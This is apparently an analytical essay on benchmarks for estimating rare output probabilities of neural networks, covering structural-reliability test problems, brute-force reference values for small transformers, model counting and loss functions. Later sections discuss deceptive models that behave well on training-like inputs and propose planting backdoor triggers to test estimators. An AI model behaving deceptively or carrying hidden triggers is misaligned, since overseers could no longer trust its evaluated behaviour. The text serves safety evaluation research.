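Most successors to subset simulation are designed to evaluate g less often, since in engineering one evaluation may require a long simulation of a structure. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) compares 39 of these methods on 20 problems with 2 to 100 inputs, including RP63 and RP111. The researchers ran each method 15 times on nearly every problem.

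The best overall method used PC-Kriging, which fits a cheap approximation of g (a polynomial plus a smooth random correction) to the values computed so far. Subset simulation then runs on the approximation, with 100,000 samples per step, and the program evaluates the real g where its sign is most uncertain. The method was limited to 130 evaluations of the real g for a problem with two inputs and 1,300 for one with 100 inputs.

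For most of the problems, the median error in β across all the methods was below 1%, but the researchers accepted errors of up to 5% when they ranked methods by how much computation they needed. A fixed percentage error in β produces a larger relative error in p̂ when failures are rarer. An estimate of β that is 5% too low makes p̂ about 1.6 times the true probability at β = 3, three times at β = 4.75, and six times at β = 6.

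No method was best on every problem. The researchers also ran the underlying samplers without any approximation, to find what caused the failures. Importance sampling centred on the point found by FORM failed on four problems, including RP63 and RP111. Naive sampling, with up to ten million samples, failed on three problems with p below 10⁻⁶. They concluded that the approximation was never the main cause of a method's failure.

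The comparison is weakest in its reference values for the rarest events. For most problems, the researchers used naive sampling until the relative error reached 1%, but for the four rarest they used a long run of subset simulation. If subset simulation cannot find some failure region, both the reference value and the winning method's estimate will omit it, and the method will still score very well.

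### A blind contest

Anyone who can see the formula for g can choose a method to suit it. TNO's 2019 contest, the Black-box Reliability Challenge, prevented this by keeping g on a server. Participants submitted inputs and received values of g, and only the organisers knew the formulas until the results came out. The challenge's *Introduction* criticises earlier comparisons for disclosing only final results and for letting analysts explore the problems to an unrealistic degree.

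The Black-box Reliability Challenge had 16 problems with a single limit-state function and 11 that combined several. Its *Challenge problems* page sets a limit of 10,000 evaluations for each problem. At that limit, naive sampling would produce one failure on average at p = 10⁻⁴ and would almost always return an estimate of 0 at p = 10⁻⁷. The limit covered only calls to the server, not computing on participants' own machines.

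Nine research groups took part in the Black-box Reliability Challenge. *Active learning for structural reliability* reports that its PC-Kriging entry was the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems, but the challenge's *Results* page has only anonymised plots. Still, the challenge is better evidence than the 20-problem comparison, because entrants couldn't adjust their settings to formulas they had not seen.

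After the contest the organisers published the formulas and reference values on the Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Reliability problems* page, and some of the values are wrong. The formulas are simple enough to integrate numerically:

| Problem | Inputs | Value listed by Black-box Reliability Challenge | Value from integrating the formula | Value in *Active learning for structural reliability* |
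|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP14 | 5 | 7.52 × 10⁻³ | about 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.69 × 10⁻⁴ |
| RP25 | 2 | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ | about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | not used |
| RP28 | 2 | 1.46 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ |
| RP31 | 2 | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ | about 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.20 × 10⁻³ |
| RP54 | 20 | 9.98 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.79 × 10⁻⁴ |

The listed values for RP14, RP25 and RP31 are wrong by factors of about 10, 7 and 18, so an accurate estimator scored against them would appear to fail. For RP28, the rarest of the 20 problems, the listed value is right and the one in *Active learning for structural reliability* is about 10% too low.

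Problems that share a name may also use different formulas. The same comparison includes a "4-branch series" problem with p = 3.85 × 10⁻⁴, less than a tenth of what the formula above gives, so it presumably used a different version. Anyone who borrows one of these problems should recompute p from the exact formula they run. This takes seconds with two inputs, and being able to do it is the main advantage of these problems over a neural network.

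*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) presents a newer suite of 20 hand-written problems, with 2 to 30 inputs and 11 types of probability distribution. The suite tests whether a system of language models can choose and run a suitable method. Failures range from common to rare, and the researchers varied the problems so that no single method would suit them all. By their rule, FORM-based methods suit eight of the problems, naive sampling six, and more advanced methods the other six.

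### How far these problems resemble a network

A language model has a limit-state function too. For a target token, it is

g(x) = (highest logit of any other token) − (logit of the target token),

which is negative when the target is the model's top choice. An estimator that misses half the failures of a two-input formula is unlikely to do better on this function, so failing the engineers' tests is a bad sign. Passing them is much weaker evidence.

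One reason is that the engineers' inputs are mostly continuous. Subset simulation explores by making small changes to these inputs, which usually change g only slightly. Tokens have no equivalent of a small change, and replacing a single word can change every logit at once. The queue's inputs are also discrete, but each step has only two possible events, and one number summarizes the past. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens at each position and no known comparable summary.

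Because RP25's formula takes a maximum, failure requires two conditions to hold at once. GPT-2 poses the same kind of problem with more conditions, since the target token comes first only if it scores higher than all 50,256 others on the same input. How often it outscores each one separately doesn't determine how often it outscores them all. In the four-branch system, any one of four conditions is enough for failure, so an estimator can look for the regions separately and add up their probabilities.

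The largest difference is that a person designed these functions, usually to contain one particular difficulty, whereas the network's function came from training. Researchers in this field consider four failure regions to be many, but the unfinished search of the small digit classifier had already found 100 dominating points. Nobody has a comparable count for a language model, and a target token may rank first in many unrelated contexts.

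The compute needed per evaluation also differs. PC-Kriging makes sense when g takes so much compute that 1,000 evaluations is a lot, but a small transformer can process tens of thousands of inputs with little compute. *Active learning for structural reliability* also leaves out problems with many hundreds or thousands of inputs, which it says would probably need special treatment. GPT-2 Small represents each token internally with 768 numbers, so even a ten-token input, treated as continuous, has 7,680 dimensions.

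## How brute force supplies reference probabilities for small networks

Wu and Hilton obtained reference probabilities for three small transformers by brute force, because a trained network has no formula to integrate. Parulekar and Liu later scored their estimator against the same values, so any errors in them affect the results of both papers.

### Four billion runs per distribution

The three transformers have one, two and four layers, whereas modern language models can have more than a hundred. All three represent each token internally with 512 numbers, have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and were trained on a mix of web text and computer code.

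Wu and Hilton drew 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model from each of eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal text. They ran the model on every input and counted how often each token ranked first. A token's reference probability is its count divided by 2³². Each run adds one to exactly one token's count, so the same set of inputs provides reference probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The 24 combinations of model and distribution took about 100 billion runs in total.

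They then kept the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and chose 256 at random for each combination, or all of them if there were fewer. The reference sample is 65,536 times as large as the estimators' budget and contains at least five hits for every target.

The sample covers almost none of the possible inputs. The hexadecimal inputs have 32 random tokens after a start marker. Even with only 16 options per position, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and 2³² runs would cover at most one in 8 × 10²⁸ of them. The reference is therefore also a naive estimate and has sampling error. For a token that never ranked first in the sample, it gives only an upper limit of about 3/2³², or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

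### Sampling error in the reference

A token with true probability p gets 2³²p hits on average, and when p is this small, the number of hits closely follows a Poisson distribution. The relative error is one over the square root of the expected hits, or 1/√(2³²p), as for any naive estimate. Parulekar and Liu calculate this error for the three rarest levels in this table, and the same formula gives the other two.

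| True probability p | Expected hits in 2³² runs | Relative error of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% |

The rarest targets have five hits, which gives a reference of 1.16 × 10⁻⁹. The usual 95% interval for a Poisson mean after five hits runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so the true probability of such a token could be from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Low counts are common. In the one-layer model, 480 of the 2,048 targets have between 5 and 19 hits, and the proportion is similar in the other two models.

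On a target like this, an estimator that returned exactly p would appear to be wrong by tens of percent. This is tolerable for now because the estimators' own errors are much larger. Parulekar and Liu put the standard deviation of the reference at no more than 0.19 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6. The errors of their own method and of Quadratic Logit Decomposition have a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 on the same scale, a factor of between 4 and more than 1,000.

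The noise would matter much more if estimators came within a factor of two of the truth. It already matters for scores that give extra weight to the rarest tokens, whose references are the least reliable. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated their comparisons using only targets with at least 20 hits, then at least 50, and some of the closer rankings changed. These cutoffs limit the relative error to about 22% and 14%, respectively.

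### Choosing targets by their counts

Wu and Hilton used the same counts to select their targets and to compute the reference probabilities. Near the lower limit of 10⁻⁹, the selection therefore includes tokens that happened to get more hits than expected and excludes tokens that got fewer.

Consider a token with p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the limit. Its expected number of hits, λ, is 2.15. It needs five hits to be selected, because four would give a reference of only 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If K is the number of hits, the chance of this is

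P(K ≥ 5) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24) ≈ 0.067.

About 7% of such tokens therefore pass, and each of them receives a reference more than twice its true probability. The average number of hits among those that pass is

E[K | K ≥ 5] = λ · P(K ≥ 4)/P(K ≥ 5),

because k times the Poisson probability of k hits equals λ times the probability of k − 1. Here the average is 5.5 hits, so the average reference is about 2.5 times p. The same calculation for other values of p shows how quickly the effect fades above the limit.

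| True probability p | Expected hits | Chance of at least five hits | Average reference among tokens that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.86 | 0.2% | 6.0 times p |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 | 7% | 2.5 times p |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 43% | 1.45 times p |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 | 93% | 1.05 times p |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 21 | over 99.9% | p |

How much this distorts the whole set of targets depends on how many tokens there are at each level of rarity. The counts that Parulekar and Liu report suggest a roughly even spread on a logarithmic scale, with somewhat more tokens at the rare end. If the spread were exactly even and continued below the limit, 43% of the tokens with five hits would have a true probability below 10⁻⁹. Many others would have a true probability above their reference, and the median token with five hits would have a reference only about 7% too high. Around 50 of the roughly 2,000 targets for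 each model would belong below the limit.

Under these assumptions, the selection bias is large for some tokens but small for the set as a whole. The bias slightly favours estimators that overestimate, because reference probabilities near the limit are more often too high than too low.

Using one sample to choose the tokens and another to supply the references would remove the bias, because the hits in the second sample would not depend on which tokens were chosen. Splitting the existing 2³² runs in half would require no new runs, but it would raise the relative error for a probability of 10⁻⁹ from 48% to 68%.

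### Exact values for very small problems

Running the network on every possible input gives p with no sampling error, because p is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that produce the target token. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens there are 2.3 billion two-token inputs, so 2³² runs would be more than enough to cover them. Three-token inputs would take 26,000 times as many runs as the 2³² in the existing reference. Longer inputs are feasible only if each position has very few options. For example, 2³² runs would cover every input with two options at each of 32 positions. Such a test would be useful for finding mistakes in an estimator's code, but it would be much simpler than estimating a probability over ordinary text.

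Binarised networks make it possible to count the inputs that have a given property without running the network on each one. Each neuron multiplies each of its input bits by 1 or −1, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs a single bit, which is 1 if the total is at least 0. A program can translate the whole network, together with the property, into a logical formula. Counting the inputs that satisfy this formula is called model counting. If the input has n bits and all inputs are equally likely, p is that count divided by 2ⁿ.

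*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduces NPAQ, a tool that performs this translation without changing the count. NPAQ then estimates the count, with a mathematical guarantee on the error. Approximate counters of this type add random constraints, each ruling out about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If s solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is s × 2ᵐ.

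The guarantee limits the relative error equally tightly however rare the event is, which is not true of naive sampling. The limit can still be loose. With the settings in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The sampled references for the transformers are more precise than that at p = 10⁻⁸.

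Yang, Tan and colleagues tested several counters on 960 problems from Baluta's group. Each problem is to count the small changes to an input that would alter the network's output. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, the exact counter Ganak solved 424. The best approximate counter, which handles the neurons directly instead of breaking them into simpler logical clauses, solved 868. For 125 of the problems, their solver proved that no such change exists, so the true probability is exactly 0, which sampling could not establish.

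Network size is the main limitation. Yang, Tan and colleagues say earlier methods of this kind worked only on toy networks with a few layers and hundreds of neurons, partly because the formula for a few hundred neurons can have millions of variables and clauses. Complicated software can also produce wrong counts. While building a system to check their solver's proofs, they found a bug in the solver that would have been hard to find with ordinary tests.

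Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, study the same kind of counting for deep neural networks in general. They give a method that counts exactly how many inputs violate a safety property. They also prove that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. They therefore also give a randomised method that needs much less computation and produces a bound on the count that holds with a stated probability.

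The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to compute probabilities directly from a network's weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. One family consists of recurrent networks, which read a sequence of numbers one at a time and update a small set of internal values after each. The numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the network has to give the position of the second largest.

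The smallest network that ARC describes from this family has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to pick the smaller one. On a plane with x₀ and x₁ as its axes, the correct boundary between the two answers is the line x₀ = x₁. The network's output is linear within each of several wedges that meet at the origin, and ARC examined the wedges one by one. In all but two, the network always gives the right answer. In the remaining two, its boundary is slightly tilted, and the gaps between the tilted boundary and the correct line add up to an angle of about 1/2¹¹ radians. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the error rate is that angle's share of a full circle:

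(1/2¹¹)/(2π) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the error rate measured by running the network. Using the exact weights instead of the rounded figure 1/2¹¹ would make the answer exact up to the computer's rounding error.

The approach soon becomes difficult because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the work by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights and produced an estimate about as efficient as random sampling. For a network with 432 parameters, ARC has not found an estimate as efficient as sampling and has published the problem as a challenge. Wu also gives an exact algorithm for the accuracy of small networks trained on this task, based on Girard's formula, which gives the area of a triangle on a sphere from its angles.

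These networks mostly err often enough for naive sampling to measure their error rates easily. The 32-parameter network is wrong 1.5% of the time and the 432-parameter network 4.7%. AlgZoo therefore tests whether a method can reason correctly from weights, but its standard task provides little evidence of how well the method estimates probabilities near 10⁻⁹. ARC also warns that an estimate for a single network could be close by chance. It recommends averaging the error over many versions of a network, made by adding noise to the weights or retraining from different random starting points.

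### How far an earlier study could check splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues compared a rare-event estimator with brute force on neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), before the work on language models. They used splitting to estimate how often a random input violates a given property. In image classification, for example, a violation meant that the network gave a wrong label after a random change to the pixels.

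Webb and colleagues' most thorough test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has six inputs and comes with 500 properties. Formal verification, which proves whether any violation exists, had shown that 172 of them can be violated and 328 cannot. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on all 500 and compared the results with those from naive sampling with 10¹⁰ samples per property.

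Splitting and naive sampling both returned 0 for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 others, but naive sampling found none for the eight properties with the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for naive sampling.

Formal verification could confirm that the eight rarest probabilities were above 0, but not that splitting had estimated them correctly. Webb and colleagues limited their detailed study of bias to properties with p above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where naive sampling would produce more than 3,000 hits. Within that range, splitting was more biased for rarer events. The bias also depended on how many samples splitting kept at each step, and keeping the best tenth worked better than keeping a quarter or half. Nobody could check whether keeping a tenth worked as well for the rarest properties.

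The reference samples became smaller as the networks became larger. This table shows the rarest event each sample could measure with a relative error of 10%, which takes about 100 hits.

| Network | Naive samples per estimate | Time per naive estimate | Lowest p with 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision predictor with 6 inputs | 10¹⁰ | about 3 minutes | 10⁻⁸ |
| Image classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 × 10⁹ | about 20 minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
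| Image classifier with about 2 million parameters | 5 × 10⁶ | about 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Splitting agreed with naive sampling on the image classifiers wherever Webb and colleagues could compare them. They also reported estimates for much rarer events. In one experiment, they treated a probability as 0 only when the estimate fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The evidence for such estimates is that 30 repeated runs gave nearly the same answer and that longer runs converged. This is reassuring, but consistent runs can all miss the same failures, as with the one-sided random walk.

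### The cost of a longer reference run

The transformers' reference probabilities have a relative error of 48% at p = 10⁻⁹. Matching that error at p = 10⁻¹² would take 4.3 trillion runs for each model and distribution, and reducing it to 10% would take 10¹⁴ runs. Even at 10⁻⁹, a 10% error would take 23 times as many runs as Wu and Hilton used.

Parulekar and Liu measured 2.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations (FLOPs) for the 65,536 runs of one importance sampler on the two-layer model, or about 3.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs per run. A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common approximation for larger models is two FLOPs per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters would then need about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for a 30-token input, or 1,200 times as many.

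The next table applies these figures to a single input distribution, with 4.3 expected hits at the lowest probability. The times are calculated for one processor that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second.

| Model | Lowest probability | Runs | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4 hours |
| Two-layer transformer | 10⁻¹² | 4.3 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 6 months |
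| 7 billion parameters | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |
| 7 billion parameters | 10⁻¹² | 4.3 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 570 years |

The runs are independent, so a thousand processors could finish the largest of these jobs in about seven months. But that job would use roughly 20 times as much compute as training the model on two trillion tokens, at the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per training token. All these figures are for an event that depends only on the model's next token. If the event depended on a 300-token response, each run would process 330 tokens instead of 30 and use about 11 times as much compute.

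## Which outputs and which inputs are tested

Each of Wu and Hilton's eight input distributions produces random strings of 21 to 34 tokens. The examples below are from Wu.

| Name | Tokens | Recipe | Part of an example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | hexadecimal characters | aa5acbf6aad468813f94 | development |
| camel | 33 | capitalised word fragments from Python code | LayoutCredServicesVirtualUse | development |
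| colon | 34 | Python code, always ending in a colon | self( def')",: | development |
| if | 34 | Python code, always starting with "if" | if: else,-post | development |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capitals and punctuation | He screamed: "ESOTTULEBOV.,WR!! | held out |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation | is invent School not found from cm | held out |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and fragments | lo no bu dees cr socialjosabil | held out |
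| icl | 29 | letters paired with words | A for American R for Return C for crack | held out |

Tokens that are common in the relevant kind of text are also common in the inputs. "icl" stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The icl prompts spell out "ARCTHEORY", giving a random word for each letter, and end with one more random letter and "for". A model that has picked up the pattern will answer with a word that starts with that last letter.

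### Why every token is independent

In all eight distributions, the token at one position has no influence on the token at any other. If Dᵢ is the distribution for position i, the probability of a whole input of k tokens is a simple product:

D(x) = D₁(x₁) × D₂(x₂) × … × D_k(x_k).

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), one of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers, requires the input tokens to be independent across positions. It still samples each position independently, but favors tokens that raise the target token's logit more on average. The weight of a sample that produces the target token is then a product of ratios, one per position, of the input token's original probability to its new one.

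The other importance sampler, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), can produce inputs whose tokens depend on each other. It takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. Whether it accepts a change depends partly on the ratio of the new input's probability under D to the old input's. When tokens are independent, this ratio is Dᵢ(new token)/Dᵢ(old token). In ordinary text, changing an early word also changes the probability of every later word, so calculating the ratio would require a second language model.

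Activation extrapolation needs only a supply of random inputs, so the tokens don't have to be independent. The Alignment Research Center says its two activation extrapolation methods could run unchanged on text written by a generative model, but the importance samplers would need adapting. It calls the restriction to independent tokens "pretty restrictive", and Hilton also conceded that distributions of independent tokens can't be very rich.

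The restriction matters because almost none of the inputs make sense. Each *english* input has 25 random tokens. Even if one random token in ten fit the words before it, only about one input in 10²⁵ would be readable throughout. A failure that occurs only on readable English would therefore have a p of at most about 10⁻²⁵ on this distribution, however common it is in real use. The references for *english* measure how the models behave on incoherent text, which is also unlike most of their training text.

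### Choosing the targets

Choosing the target tokens at random stops the researchers from picking tokens that suit a method they prefer. The range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ follows from the budget of 65,536 model calls. With that budget, naive sampling has a 48% chance of at least one hit at p = 10⁻⁵, 6% at 10⁻⁶ and less than 1% at 10⁻⁷. If the targets were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, naive sampling would return 0 for about 94% of them.

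The bottom of the range suits Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), because it is just above the probabilities at which QLD would also start to return 0. QLD pairs up components of different activations, so 65,536 activations give it 4.3 billion pairs. If the components are independent, an event with p = 10⁻⁹ should appear in about four of those pairs. At p = 10⁻¹² the expected number is 0.004, and QLD would usually return 0.

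Every combination of model and distribution had 256 targets except hexadecimal inputs on the two larger models, where only 159 and 135 tokens qualified, probably because a model that reads random hexadecimal text nearly always predicts more of it. Wu and Hilton's main scores average over the eight distributions, so each of those 135 tokens counts 1.9 times as much as a token from any other distribution.

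The spread of the targets' probabilities also determines how well an estimator can do without looking at the target. Wu and Hilton's baseline gives the same answer for every target in a distribution, using the constant with the lowest loss. Under squared log error, that loss is the variance of ln p across the targets. If the targets are evenly spread on a log scale, widening their range from four powers of ten to eight would quadruple the loss. The baseline's loss differs between distributions because their spreads differ, so a method's loss on *hex* means little until it is compared with the baseline's loss on *hex*.

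Wu and Hilton treat this baseline as the performance of naive sampling because naive sampling gives the same estimate, 0, for nearly every target. But choosing the best constant requires the reference probabilities. Someone with a new model would not have these, and would also have to choose the event before knowing whether its probability was anywhere near 10⁻⁷.

### Guarding against overfitting

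Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions in the table and ran them on the other four only after the methods were final. They did this because trying many versions of a method on the same distributions may produce one that happens to suit those distributions. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets.

This split is a better check than a random one would have been, because three of the development distributions imitate Python code and the other is hexadecimal, while the held-out ones consist mostly of natural-language words or letters. But it tests methods only on new inputs. Both halves use the same three models, independent tokens and single-token targets, so a method that depends on any of these could still pass.

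Parulekar and Liu used the same split when they developed their estimator. The held-out half will become less useful as more groups publish results on it, because each new group can see which kinds of methods did well on it.

The importance samplers have a temperature setting, which controls how strongly they favour inputs that raise the target's logit. Wu and Hilton tuned it on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are outside the test range. Ten million naive samples are enough to measure the rarest of these to within 10%, so someone could tune the samplers the same way on a somewhat larger model without a reference run of four billion samples.

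The drawback is that the best setting for a fairly rare event may be too weak for a much rarer one. In the earlier normal-tail example, a sampler centred on 3.72 is well suited to an event with p = 10⁻⁴. For the event X > 6, with p about 10⁻⁹, that sampler needs about 13,000 draws for a relative error of 10%, while a sampler centred on 6 needs about 690. Naive sampling would need far more draws than either.

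### What the targets leave out

Wu and Hilton left out every token that never ranked first in the reference sample, so the benchmark can't detect false alarms on those tokens. An estimator could return 10⁻⁷ for thousands of tokens that practically never rank first without changing its score. This is a realistic worry for QLD, which tends to overestimate the rarest targets.

Testers could fix part of this problem without new reference runs. For a token with no hits in the reference sample, they could penalise any estimate well above the token's upper limit of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate of 10⁻⁷, for example, is certainly far too high, because a token with that probability would get about 429 hits.

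The targets also leave out longer outputs. Alignment Research Center points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. The behaviour that developers fear usually takes many tokens, or a series of actions in the outside world. Angell and colleagues come closer to this by studying the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a given query, but there the response is random rather than the input.

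QLD is easier to apply when the target is a single token. A token ranks first when its logit is higher than each of the 48,261 others, and in these models the activations that satisfy this condition form one convex region. For any value of one component, the values of the other that produce the target therefore form a single interval. This means QLD can count how many of billions of pairs produce the target by sorting, without checking each pair. A property such as "the response contains buggy code" depends on many activations and on a judgement about the text, so there is no reason to expect the activations that produce it to form a convex region.

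### Accidents and triggers

A random token that occasionally ranks first may be a poor stand-in for a failure with a specific trigger. If the target is "tree", words about wood or gardens probably raise its logit a little, even on inputs where another token ranks first. A search can therefore improve an input step by step, and ordinary inputs contain some information about the rare inputs where "tree" ranks first.

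Suppose that a model outputs "tree" only when three particular tokens appear at three particular positions, and that each token has a 1/1,000 probability of appearing at its position. The tokens are drawn independently, so p is 10⁻⁹. A unit in the network that switches on only when all three tokens are present could leave the logit of "tree" unchanged on every other input. Inputs with one or two of the tokens would then give no guidance to a search that tries to raise this logit. Inputs with two of the tokens would also be rare, with an average of only 0.2 among 65,536 random inputs. A distribution fitted to the final activations would describe the ordinary inputs and give no indication that the three tokens together produce "tree".

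However, each of the three tokens appears separately in about 66 of those inputs. Hilton described how a method that examines the model's internals could use this. It might find three neurons that each detect one detail, determine from the weights that something bad happens if all three fire together, and work out how likely that is without finding an input that makes them all fire. QLD can't do this because it uses only the last layer. Also, none of the random targets is known to have such a trigger.

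Wu discusses deceptive models, which behave well whenever an input might come from training. In Wu's view, the worst failures would come from structure that the model relies on to pursue a goal. An estimator would have to account for that structure, but could guess roughly at parts of the network that training had shaped only by accident. When a model ranks a random token first on word salad, the cause is probably closer to an accident. If so, an estimator's score on these targets might not show whether it can find triggers. Wu and Hilton say that a test for deceptive models would need a definition of catastrophe too demanding for a model to meet by accident. A definition based on a single token clearly doesn't meet that standard.

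### The hash function

Wu and Hilton also use the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. This model becomes a target within the benchmark's range if the event is that the first 28 of the hash's 256 bits are all 0.

Changing one token of the input scrambles the whole hash, so an input whose hash starts with 27 zeros is no better a starting point for a search than any other. No known search does substantially better than trying inputs at random. With 65,536 tries, the chance of finding at least one success is about 1 in 4,096, so an importance sampler would almost always return 0.

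The probability is nevertheless easy to estimate. If each bit is treated as an independent fair coin, then

p̂ = (1/2)²⁸ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁹.

A reference run of 2³² inputs should contain about 16 successes, so it could check this estimate. The example is weak evidence for any particular way of reading activations, because the estimate relies on knowing that the model computes a hash, which cryptographers designed to look random, whereas nobody designed a language model's activations to be independent.

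### A harder set of targets

A more demanding test would include triggers that the testers had planted themselves. They could train a small transformer to output a chosen token whenever two particular tokens appear at set positions. If r is the probability of the trigger under D, then

p = r·a + (1 − r)·b,

where a is the chance of the target when the trigger is present and b is the chance when it is absent. With a probability of 10⁻⁴ for each of the two tokens, r is exactly 10⁻⁸. A few thousand runs with the trigger inserted would measure a. If 2³² ordinary runs without the trigger never produced the target, b would be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 7% of r. For a reliable trigger, that reference would be more precise than counting hits, which has a relative error of 15% at this probability.

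For much rarer triggers, b could be larger than r·a without anyone knowing, so the testers would have only a lower limit on p, though that would still be enough to show that an estimate of 0 was wrong. The triggers should also vary in how well they are hidden. Wu notes that cryptographic methods can give some classifiers backdoors that no efficient test can detect, and hopes that access to the whole training process would expose them. Testers would therefore have to decide whether an estimator may see the training record or only the finished weights.

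The test should also include connected text and longer outputs, perhaps at higher probabilities. For example, a generative model could write 30-token prompts, and the event could be that a 20-token response contains a certain phrase. If the event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, computing a reference value with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs. For the two-layer transformer and a generator of the same size, that would take roughly a quarter of an hour on the single processor assumed in the earlier time estimates.

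## Loss functions for estimates that span many orders of magnitude

An estimator's score on a set of targets is its average loss, and the targets in Wu and Hilton's benchmark differ in probability by a factor of up to 10,000. The loss therefore has to weight an error on the rarest target about as heavily as the same relative error on the most common one. Squared error, (p̂ − p)², gives far too little weight to errors on rare targets.

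If p = 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. If p = 10⁻⁵, an estimate that is only 1% off has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10,000 times as large. The average squared error over both targets is therefore almost the same whether the estimator returns 0 or the exact probability for the rarer event.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models, also gives too little weight to errors on small probabilities, though less severely than squared error. When probabilities are small, the excess loss from reporting p̂ instead of p is close to p ln(p/p̂) − p + p̂. For a fixed relative error, this is proportional to p, so the same relative error adds 10,000 times as much loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. Under squared error, it adds 100 million times as much.

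Dividing the squared error by p², where p is the true probability, makes the loss independent of scale but still penalizes underestimates far too little. An estimate of 0 always has a loss of 1, and any estimate above 2p has a larger loss, so an estimator can guarantee an average loss of 1 by always returning 0.

### Two losses based on the ratio

Researchers in this field mostly use two losses that depend only on the ratio of p̂ to p:

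- squared log error: (ln p̂ − ln p)²
- Itakura–Saito loss: p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

Wu and Hilton use Itakura–Saito loss for their main results and also report squared log error. Itakura–Saito loss comes from work on speech transmission in the 1960s. It is also regularly used, under the name QLIKE, to score forecasts of how much a financial asset's price will vary, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026).

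| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 21.2 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 2 times too high | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| exactly right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times too low | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 21.2 |

For small errors, Itakura–Saito loss is close to half the squared log error, but the two differ for large errors. When p̂ is far too high, the term p/p̂ almost vanishes and Itakura–Saito loss grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which p̂ is off. When p̂ is far too low, p/p̂ dominates and the loss grows in proportion to that factor.

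A few severe underestimates can therefore account for most of an average Itakura–Saito loss. One estimate 100 times too low adds as much to the total loss as 67 estimates ten times too high. In a set of 256 targets, a single estimate 1,000 times too low adds 3.9 to the average. Both losses are infinite for an estimate of 0, so testers have to handle zero estimates separately.

### What an uncertain forecaster should report

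Suppose that a forecaster is unsure about p and wants the lowest expected loss. Let E denote an average over the forecaster's beliefs about p. The expected Itakura–Saito loss of reporting p̂ is

E[p]/p̂ + ln p̂ − E[ln p] − 1.

The derivative of the expected Itakura–Saito loss with respect to p̂ is −E[p]/p̂² + 1/p̂, which is 0 when p̂ = E[p]. The best report is therefore the arithmetic mean of the forecaster's beliefs, which makes the loss proper.

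The expected squared log error is

(ln p̂ − E[ln p])² + Var(ln p),

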